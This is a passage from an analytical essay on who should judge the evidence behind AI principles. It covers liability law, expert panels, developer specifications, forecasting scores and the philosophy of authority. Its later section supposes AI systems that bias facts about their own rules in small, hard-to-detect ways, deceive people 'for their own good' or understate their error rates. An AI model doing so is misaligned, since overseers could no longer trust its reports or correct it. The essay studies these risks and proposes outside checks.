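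The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) will replace the 1985 directive for products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. It counts software as a product, so it will cover commercial AI systems. It will not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

Article 11(1)(e) keeps the defense but extends the relevant period to include the time during which the product is within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply software updates. On a natural reading, a developer that can still update its AI system cannot rely only on what people knew at launch. If researchers make a defect discoverable two years later, the developer will have to take that into account.

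Article 18 lets member states withhold the defense under certain conditions. In a state that does so, a manufacturer must pay even if nobody could have discovered the defect, which amounts to applying the truth standard to compensation. European law therefore allows the cost of an honest mistake to fall on either the manufacturer or the injured person. The product was defective under either rule, and the defense only excuses the manufacturer from paying.

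### What it costs to keep a principle open

A developer that puts facts into its principles can limit the damage by setting dates for reviewing them. The new directive, for example, requires the European Commission to evaluate it by December 9, 2030, and every five years after that.

Five years between reviews would be far too long for many facts. If new evidence has a 10 percent chance each year of overturning a claim, the chance that it does so within five years is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41 percent. Researchers overturn some kinds of claims much more often than others, so one review date won't suit them all. Even with yearly reviews, Facebook's rule would have stayed in place until February 2022.

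Frequent revision also has drawbacks, because each time the rule changes, the developer has to retrain and test the model and users have to learn what has changed. Suppose that in the chatbot example each change adds a loss of 3, and treat the losses in the table as covering the period until the next review. If there is no protection, adopting precautions reduces the expected loss by $100p - 10$, where $p$ is the credence that the chatbot has feelings. That exceeds 3 only if $p$ is above 0.13. Dropping precautions already in place reduces the expected loss by $10 - 100p$, which exceeds 3 only if $p$ is below 0.07. Between those figures, people should keep whichever rule they have. This prevents the rule from changing with every new survey, but two companies with the same evidence may then treat their chatbots differently only because they started with different rules.

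Reviews can also undo agreements to share risks. If the two farmers could reopen their contract whenever new evidence arrived, the lucky one would back out after the forecast. They should therefore agree not to renegotiate because of evidence about whose farm is hit. They could still reopen the contract for new evidence about how to prevent hail damage, because it might help them both.

Conditional clauses give more power to whoever supplies the facts. If an AI system repeats a health agency's summary of the evidence on vaccines, the people who write the summary can change what millions of users hear without anyone amending a principle. If the principle were "say that the vaccine is safe", a developer who wanted to change the system's answer would have to change a sentence that everyone can read. Publishing a dated list of the facts a system currently relies on, with reasons for each, would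 restore some of that openness.

A few facts may be worth including in the principles. A campaign like the tobacco industry's could distort a summary of current evidence, but it would have less effect on an AI system whose principles included the fact that smoking causes lung cancer. Including a fact is reasonable when someone is more likely to manipulate the evidence than to discover that the fact is wrong. The claim that a new vaccine is safe would not usually qualify, because doctors may still find rare side effects after millions of people have received it.

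## Whose estimate of the evidence should count?

Somebody has to judge the evidence before it can be used to correct anyone's beliefs. The *estimator* is the person, body or system whose judgment the procedure uses. In the chatbot example, the parties might agree on all the losses and on the schedule that turns a credence into a rule, but the rule would still depend on the estimator's credence. Three estimators might read the same papers and arrive at credences of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.9. The chatbot would get no protection under the first, precautions under the second and full protection under the third.

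### Scientific panels

An international panel of scientists looks like the safest choice, and two such panels now cover AI. More than a hundred experts helped write the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Over thirty countries and several international organizations nominated advisers, but the writers kept control of the text. The United Nations General Assembly created the other panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its forty members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer.

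Both bodies summarize research and leave policy to others. That suits minimal idealization, which requires someone to supply facts without choosing values. The bodies' mixed membership also makes their members' agreement more credible, for the reasons Anderson gave.

When a hundred experts have to agree on a text, often all they can agree to say is that they disagree. Bengio's report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may choose useless measures if they act early on thin evidence, or leave people unprotected if they wait. The parties to a hypothetical agreement already know they face this dilemma. They need an estimate of how likely the danger is, which a statement that every expert can sign may not give. A yearly report also can't correct beliefs about models released since its last edition.

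A panel could help the parties more by publishing each member's credence. With forty figures for the chatbot, the parties could see whether precautions were the best rule under every one. Some members would dislike this because a published number can embarrass them later, but that risk would also give them a reason to estimate carefully.

### Governments

President Trump's order of July 2025 on AI in the federal government lets agencies buy only language models that meet two principles. The principle of truth-seeking requires a model to put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The principle of ideological neutrality forbids it to favor dogmas, and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as one.

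The first principle resembles the evidence standard but doesn't specify who decides whether information is reliable. Under guidance the Office of Management and Budget issued in December 2025, agencies are to write the principles into contracts, ask vendors for documentation, and give users a way to report outputs that break the rules. So in practice the vendor judges the evidence first, and the agency can object afterward.

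The argument for letting governments judge the evidence is that voters can remove them, but governments often have a stake in the answer. A health ministry that has just bought fifty million doses of a vaccine has an interest in concluding that it is safe, and a new administration may reverse the official view without any new study.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, distinguish two ways a law can interfere with what a model tells people. It may require the model to leave something out, as European rules on delisting search results do. The model can still mention that a law affected its answer, or the developer can publish the kinds of legal limits it applies. A law may instead require the model to assert something false. No honest answer would comply, so the developer has to obey or leave the market.

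Parties who get their facts from a government can see that something is missing when it forbids a topic, and they can allow for the gap. They can't do this when it orders a falsehood, because the false belief they form looks like all their other beliefs.

### What the developers tell their models

Developers have already had to answer this question because their models discuss disputed facts every day. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be *calibrated*, so that, for example, it is right about 80 percent of the time when it claims to be 80 percent sure. Anthropic wants Claude to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with the positions of "official scientific or government bodies". Where the evidence is clear, as it is about the shape of the earth, Claude should generally say so plainly. Anthropic's reason for setting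 high standards of honesty, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, is that people need to be able to trust what increasingly capable and influential AI systems tell them about the world.

For Claude, an official position is therefore one more piece of evidence. A model that followed this instruction in 1954 could have warned a doctor about high oxygen while hospitals were still recommending it. It could also misread a bad study and contradict a health agency's sound advice in a million conversations on the same day.

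Anthropic has a partial safeguard against this. Training is far from perfect, so the company wants humans to be able to find and correct a model's "mistaken views" before they spread or do harm. Users therefore have to trust Claude to judge the evidence and people at Anthropic to judge Claude's views.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec, which it calls its formal framework for model behavior. The document now has five main values, including honesty and transparency. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should be open about what they know and don't know, though OpenAI admits that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that objectivity remains one of the firmer requirements. A user or developer may explicitly ask for a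 particular point of view, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it predicts they would like to hear.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes one of OpenAI's examples, in which users who have called themselves committed Democrats ask about a Supreme Court decision. They should get both sides' arguments unless they have requested a partisan view.

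This keeps people's politics from determining their evidence. But whether a court decided well is partly a question of values, and presenting both sides works less well for questions of fact. Someone who asks about the shape of the earth should not get equally long arguments for both sides. Earlier editions of the Model Spec dealt with this by having the model explain how much support each view has. In a conversation, the model still has to judge that support.

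| Text | What a model should rely on | Who judges the evidence in practice |
|---|---|---|
| US order of July 2025 | Reliable information, with uncertainty where it is incomplete or contradictory | The vendor, and then the agency that buys the model |
| Anthropic's constitution | Evidence and sound reasoning, even against official bodies | Claude, subject to correction by people |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | An objective view, unless someone asks for a particular perspective | The model, under OpenAI's rules |

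The two companies' texts also differ in how easily an outsider can check whether a model follows them. thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds that OpenAI still writes rules of action whereas Anthropic emphasizes character, and thinks the gap has probably widened. A researcher can test OpenAI's rule about political users by asking the model the same question twice, saying she is a Democrat the first time and a Republican the second. No such simple test exists for good judgment about evidence. Anthropic concedes that clear rules make violations easier to identify and rely less on the good sense of whoever follows them. It prefers judgment in most cases because rules often don't cover the situation that arises.

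A developer knows its model better than anyone else and can correct an error within days. But it also earns money from the model, and it can sell more with fewer restrictions if the evidence shows that the model is reliable, harmless and free of feelings. This conflict of interest is most serious when the disputed fact is about the model itself.

### Beliefs about the AI itself

An experiment with a simulated self-driving car shows that people's beliefs about an AI system affect what they want from it. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare examples of a system's behavior and training favors the ones they prefer. They showed one group a video of the car driving well, another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third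 group no video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious.

Participants who had watched the crashes preferred caution more often than those who had watched the good driving. The effect was small but statistically significant ($p = 0.015$). The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had 46 people after exclusions and the analysis covered only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

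The participants in this experiment learned, or thought they learned, something about the car, but none of them changed their mind about how much safety matters. If the parties to an agreement about self-driving cars get their facts from a manufacturer, the manufacturer can therefore influence the agreement by choosing which video to show them.

Dandekar and colleagues propose a test for honest use of this power. Showing people a representative sample of what the system currently does, including its failures, is truthful calibration, while hiding the failures to get the answers one wants is manipulation. This is a good test, but outsiders can apply it only if they know what a representative sample looks like.

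They also ask what people *ought* to believe about a system while they train it. They answer that people should hold whatever beliefs would lead to the best trained system, and they accept that working these out may require "oracle knowledge". Accurate beliefs usually do best. For example, someone who wrongly assumes that a car never makes mistakes will prefer a short road along a cliff to a longer road inland, and the car she trains may go over the edge.

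One of their simulations gives a mixed result, however. A simulated agent crossed a grid with cliffs in it and sometimes moved at random. When it moved at random half the time, training by someone who knew this produced an average score of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for training by someone who assumed perfect control. When it moved at random a tenth of the time, the person who wrongly assumed perfect control did better, with 3.11 against 1.47. An estimator who cared only about results would have left that person's mistake in place. The parties should know whether their estimator is trying to correct beliefs or to get good outcomes, since the two aims can conflict.

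Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, come closer to correcting beliefs as such. They want to limit how AI systems change people's preferences over time, and one of their limits concerns factual errors behind those preferences. They cite their own earlier finding that students' preferences about education rest partly on inaccurate folk theories and change when someone corrects them. A system should not, on average, make such errors worse:

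$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{E}(b_{t+1})\right] \le \mathcal{E}(b_t).$$

Here $b_t$ is what a person believes at time $t$, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures how far that belief is from "an appropriate evidential standard". The limit applies to each factual belief that affects the person's preferences, but not to moral disagreements.

Kanwal and Tran do not say who sets the standard. They leave open how to estimate error, and they advise caution where reliable evidence is scarce. But the choice of standard can determine whether a system complies with the rule. Suppose a conversation with a chatbot lowers a user's credence that the chatbot has feelings from 0.5 to 0.3. If the evidential standard is 0.2, the user's error has fallen from 0.3 to 0.1, and the chatbot has complied. If the standard is 0.6, the error has risen from 0.1 to 0.3, and the chatbot has broken the rule.

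The limit is also weaker than the correction that a hypothetical agreement needs, because a system can satisfy it while leaving a user's mistaken beliefs unchanged.

### Forecasters and their scores

A natural way to choose among estimators is to see who has been right. The usual measure for forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better. If the probability of the event is $p$ and she reports $q$, her expected score is

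$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

She expects her best score when she reports exactly what she believes. Kazeev and Phan argue that an outcome, unlike a human rater, "cannot be flattered". They therefore want developers to test models for factual accuracy with scores of this kind and with calibration tests, instead of asking people which answers they like.

Well-informed groups can differ a great deal. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The median expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The two groups argued with each other for months and barely changed their estimates. Parties who thought a precaution worthwhile only above a 1 percent risk would adopt it if they relied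 on the experts and reject it if they relied on the superforecasters.

Nobody can score those answers yet, but one of the tournament's shorter-term questions has been settled. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts 8.6 percent, that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did in July 2025. Both groups had badly underestimated progress, although the experts were closer.

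The experts may still be wrong about extinction, because predicting mathematical results takes different knowledge from predicting how governments and companies will respond to a dangerous system. A single surprising event can also make people who expect rapid progress in everything look accurate, even if they are usually wrong. Forecasting records are most useful when there are many similar questions and the answers arrive quickly, but few of the long-run facts behind a principle for AI meet those conditions.

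### Giving more weight to whoever predicted better

If the parties keep their own beliefs, their track records can affect whom the agreement favors as well as whom they consult. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, proved in 2017 that an efficient agreement between people with different beliefs will gradually shift in favor of whoever predicts better. An agreement is efficient in this sense, or *Pareto optimal*, if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another, as each party judges it. Nishant Desai, Critch and Stuart Russell developed the result in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018).

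Suppose the two school districts from the earlier example buy an AI planning system together. It can do 100 days of work next year, which they must divide. A's credence that the AI tutor works is still 0.9 and B's is still 0.1, and a study will settle whether it does before the planning system's work begins. Each district values days of work logarithmically, as the cautious farmer valued money.

They could simply take 50 days each. But they would both prefer a contract that gives A 90 days and B 10 if the tutor works, and the reverse if it doesn't. By its own beliefs, each district has a 90 percent chance of getting 90 days. That prospect is worth as much to it as a certain

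$$90^{0.9} \times 10^{0.1} \approx 72$$

days. Now suppose the tutor works. A gets 90 days and B gets 10.

The following year they disagree about another question. A gives 0.6 to what turns out to be the right answer, and B gives it 0.3. The ratio between their shares was 9 to 1, and an efficient contract now doubles it to 18 to 1, leaving B with about five days. In general, after observations $o_1, \dots, o_t$, an efficient policy maximizes

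$$\sum_i w_i \, P_i(o_1, \dots, o_t) \, \mathbb{E}_i\left[U_i \mid o_1, \dots, o_t\right],$$

where $w_i$ is person $i$'s weight at the start, $P_i$ is the probability she gave to what has happened, and $U_i$ is what she gets out of the policy, which she estimates from her own beliefs. The weights change just as they would if someone began with odds on which party's view of the world was correct and then updated those odds by Bayes' rule.

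The defense of this arrangement is that everyone wanted it. If the districts insisted on equal shares, they would give up a contract that both preferred. B also cannot easily complain about losing a bet its officials were eager to make.

Many people would still call the result unfair. Children in B need planning as much as they did before the study, and they made no prediction about the tutor. A's officials may have been right by luck, or because a richer district could pay for better research. The loss continues until B predicts better than A, and it can become permanent. If B's officials had been certain that the tutor would fail, they would have given zero credence to what happened, and their share would be zero in every later year.

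The contract is another case of spurious unanimity, and in a hypothetical agreement nobody has actually signed it, so the main defense is missing.

Correcting the parties' beliefs first removes the problem. If both districts have the same credence, each new observation multiplies both weights by the same number, and the shares stay at 50 days each. Track records can then decide how much weight each *estimator's* opinion gets, without touching the weight of anyone's interests. Suppose two research groups start out with equal standing and give the tutor 0.9 and 0.1. After the study, they have weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If they next put the chance that a reading program works at 0.7 and 0.2, the parties' shared credence is

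$$0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.65,$$

instead of the plain average of 0.45. A group that predicts badly loses influence over what the parties believe, and district B keeps its planning days.

### When the machine supplies the facts

The best forecaster might eventually be an AI system. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition*, an AI system would act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up closer together. The system could add only its own conclusions to what people know, so in practice the proposal uses an evidence standard with the system as estimator, although "if we knew more" sounds like the truth standard. The system would also have to estimate how the added knowledge would change what people want.

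Yudkowsky wanted the machine to act only where its predictions of people's wishes converged. This safeguard is sensible, but it depends on how well the machine measures its own uncertainty. If the machine is overconfident, its predictions will converge when they should not.

Kazeev and Phan object that the proposal assumes the machine is accurate. They would test accuracy directly, because people can already check a system's answers against the world but can't check what an idealized humanity would want.

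Such tests should count wrong answers as well as correct ones. In 2025 OpenAI compared two of its smaller models on a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and declined to answer the other 52 percent. o4-mini would be a much worse estimator despite its slightly higher share of correct answers, because it would have given the parties about three times as many false beliefs. When a model declines to answer, it leaves the parties' beliefs unchanged.

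A new problem arises when an AI system supplies the facts that determine its own rules. Suppose a hospital lets a system read scans alone if it misses fewer than 1 percent of tumors. The system estimates that it misses 0.5 percent, so the radiologists stop checking. In fact it misses 3 percent, or 300 of the next 10,000 tumors. Without a second reader, only one miss in ten is discovered within the year. The hospital's records then show 30 misses, a rate of 0.3 percent, and everyone concludes that the system misses even fewer tumors than it estimated.

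In this case an outside check is easy, because radiologists can reread a random sample of scans. If the sample contains 200 tumors, they should find about six misses, compared with the one expected from the system's own figure.

The chatbot case is harder, partly because there is no scan to reread. If the chatbot's own answers count as evidence about whether it has feelings, they help decide how well people must treat it. A company can train a chatbot to claim or deny feelings, so neither answer is strong evidence. A different company's model would have less at stake, but it has probably learned from many of the same texts.

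A system could also be accurate in general and biased only on questions that affect its own rules. Suppose examiners give it 1,000 questions, ten of which affect its principles, and it shifts its probability by 0.3 in its own favor on each of those ten. This adds $0.3^2 = 0.09$ to its expected Brier score on the ten questions but only 0.0009 to its average over the whole test, which is too little to notice. The examiners have to score such questions separately, and ten are too few for a reliable result, so they would need to write many more whose answers they know and the system doesn't.

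A system can be biased in this way without a selfish motive. Kazeev and Phan point out that a system trained to produce good outcomes may learn to deceive people for their own good, since a patient who is overconfident in a treatment is more likely to keep taking it. A system that supplied facts to the parties could likewise overstate a danger because frightened parties choose safer rules. Kazeev and Phan would therefore make honesty a fixed limit that better results cannot override. They suggest testing for it by rewording a question in several ways and checking whether the model's expressed confidence still matches its internal probabilities. This test would catch a model that misreports its estimate, but not one that faithfully reports a wrong estimate.

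The simplest outside check is to run the agreement again with facts from another source. If the parties choose the same principle whether they rely on the system, a scientific panel or a rival company's model, the system's bias hasn't affected the result. If they choose differently, people know which facts to investigate first. This check requires keeping several estimators available. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) recommends something similar for AI oversight in general, with many legitimate centers instead of one institution that everything has to pass through.

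### What makes you boss?

Even an estimator who passed every test would face an objection from the philosopher David Estlund. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund accepted that political questions have correct answers and that some people know them better than others, but he denied that this entitles those people to rule. To anyone who thinks it does, he replied, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

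Estlund held that nobody may exercise authority over people on grounds that some of them could reasonably reject. People can reasonably doubt almost any claim about who the political experts are. For example, someone could reasonably object to giving educated people more votes. Education presumably helps people judge policies, but educated people may also share some bias that nobody has identified yet, and that bias may do more harm than their education does good. The objector doesn't have to prove this.

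A user who is certain that the chatbot is a mere machine could make the same complaint. The estimator has replaced his credence with 0.3, so the operator forbids him to insult the chatbot. Even if 0.3 is an excellent estimate, he may ask what gave the estimator the right to replace his credence.

The reply that the estimator has no authority over the parties is convincing as long as they still have a choice to make. She then only informs them, as a meteorologist who predicts hail informs farmers without telling them what to plant. But once the parties have agreed on a schedule that turns credences into rules, her estimate determines which rule applies, and moving it from 0.09 to 0.11 changes what the operator may forbid.

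Another reply comes from Joseph Raz, who thought authority is legitimate when people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by deciding for themselves. A patient who wants to avoid a dangerous drug interaction does better by following the pharmacist's advice. The parties want rules that suit the facts, so they have the same sort of reason to follow a reliable estimator. But Raz's condition does not settle who decides whether it is met. A patient can usually change pharmacists, whereas users who disagree about the chatbot still have to live under one rule.

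Jason Brennan reversed the complaint by comparing voters to a jury. He argued that people have a right not to be subject to incompetent decisions, just as a defendant has a right to a competent jury. If the procedure doesn't correct the user who is certain, his mistake may help to decide how everyone treats a being that can suffer. The chatbot's trustee could then ask what made the user boss. Leaving beliefs uncorrected is therefore not neutral, but this doesn't establish which expert should correct them.

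Estlund's own solution was to base authority on a procedure. He thought democratic decisions bind people because democracy is fair in a way everyone can accept and also tends to do better than chance. A jury's verdict has legal force for a similar reason, even when a spectator knows better. Similarly, a legislature could appoint the estimator for a fixed term, require her to publish her reasons, and let people appeal. The user would then have an answer to his question that didn't depend on the estimator being right.

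Appointing an estimator fairly would not make her accurate. Kazeev and Phan similarly observe that majorities have often endorsed bad norms and that a legitimate process can have a poor result. Laukkonen and colleagues separate *consented guidance*, in which users authorize a system to help them pursue their own goals, from *technocratic imposition*, in which someone else sets those goals. An estimator of facts does not set people's goals, but she affects people who never consented to her, because a shared rule requires a shared credence.

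The parties could try to choose the estimator as part of the agreement, but they would need correct beliefs about which candidates are reliable, and someone would have to supply those beliefs too. The regress has to stop at something people can judge without already trusting an estimator. Under Reid's condition, that citizens can see reason to defer, they would look at credentials and at how a consensus formed. A published record of predictions is better where one exists, since anyone can compare it with what happened. Nobody has such a record on machine feelings, so an estimator who supplies a credence about them can cite her reasons and how she was chosen, but not her past success.
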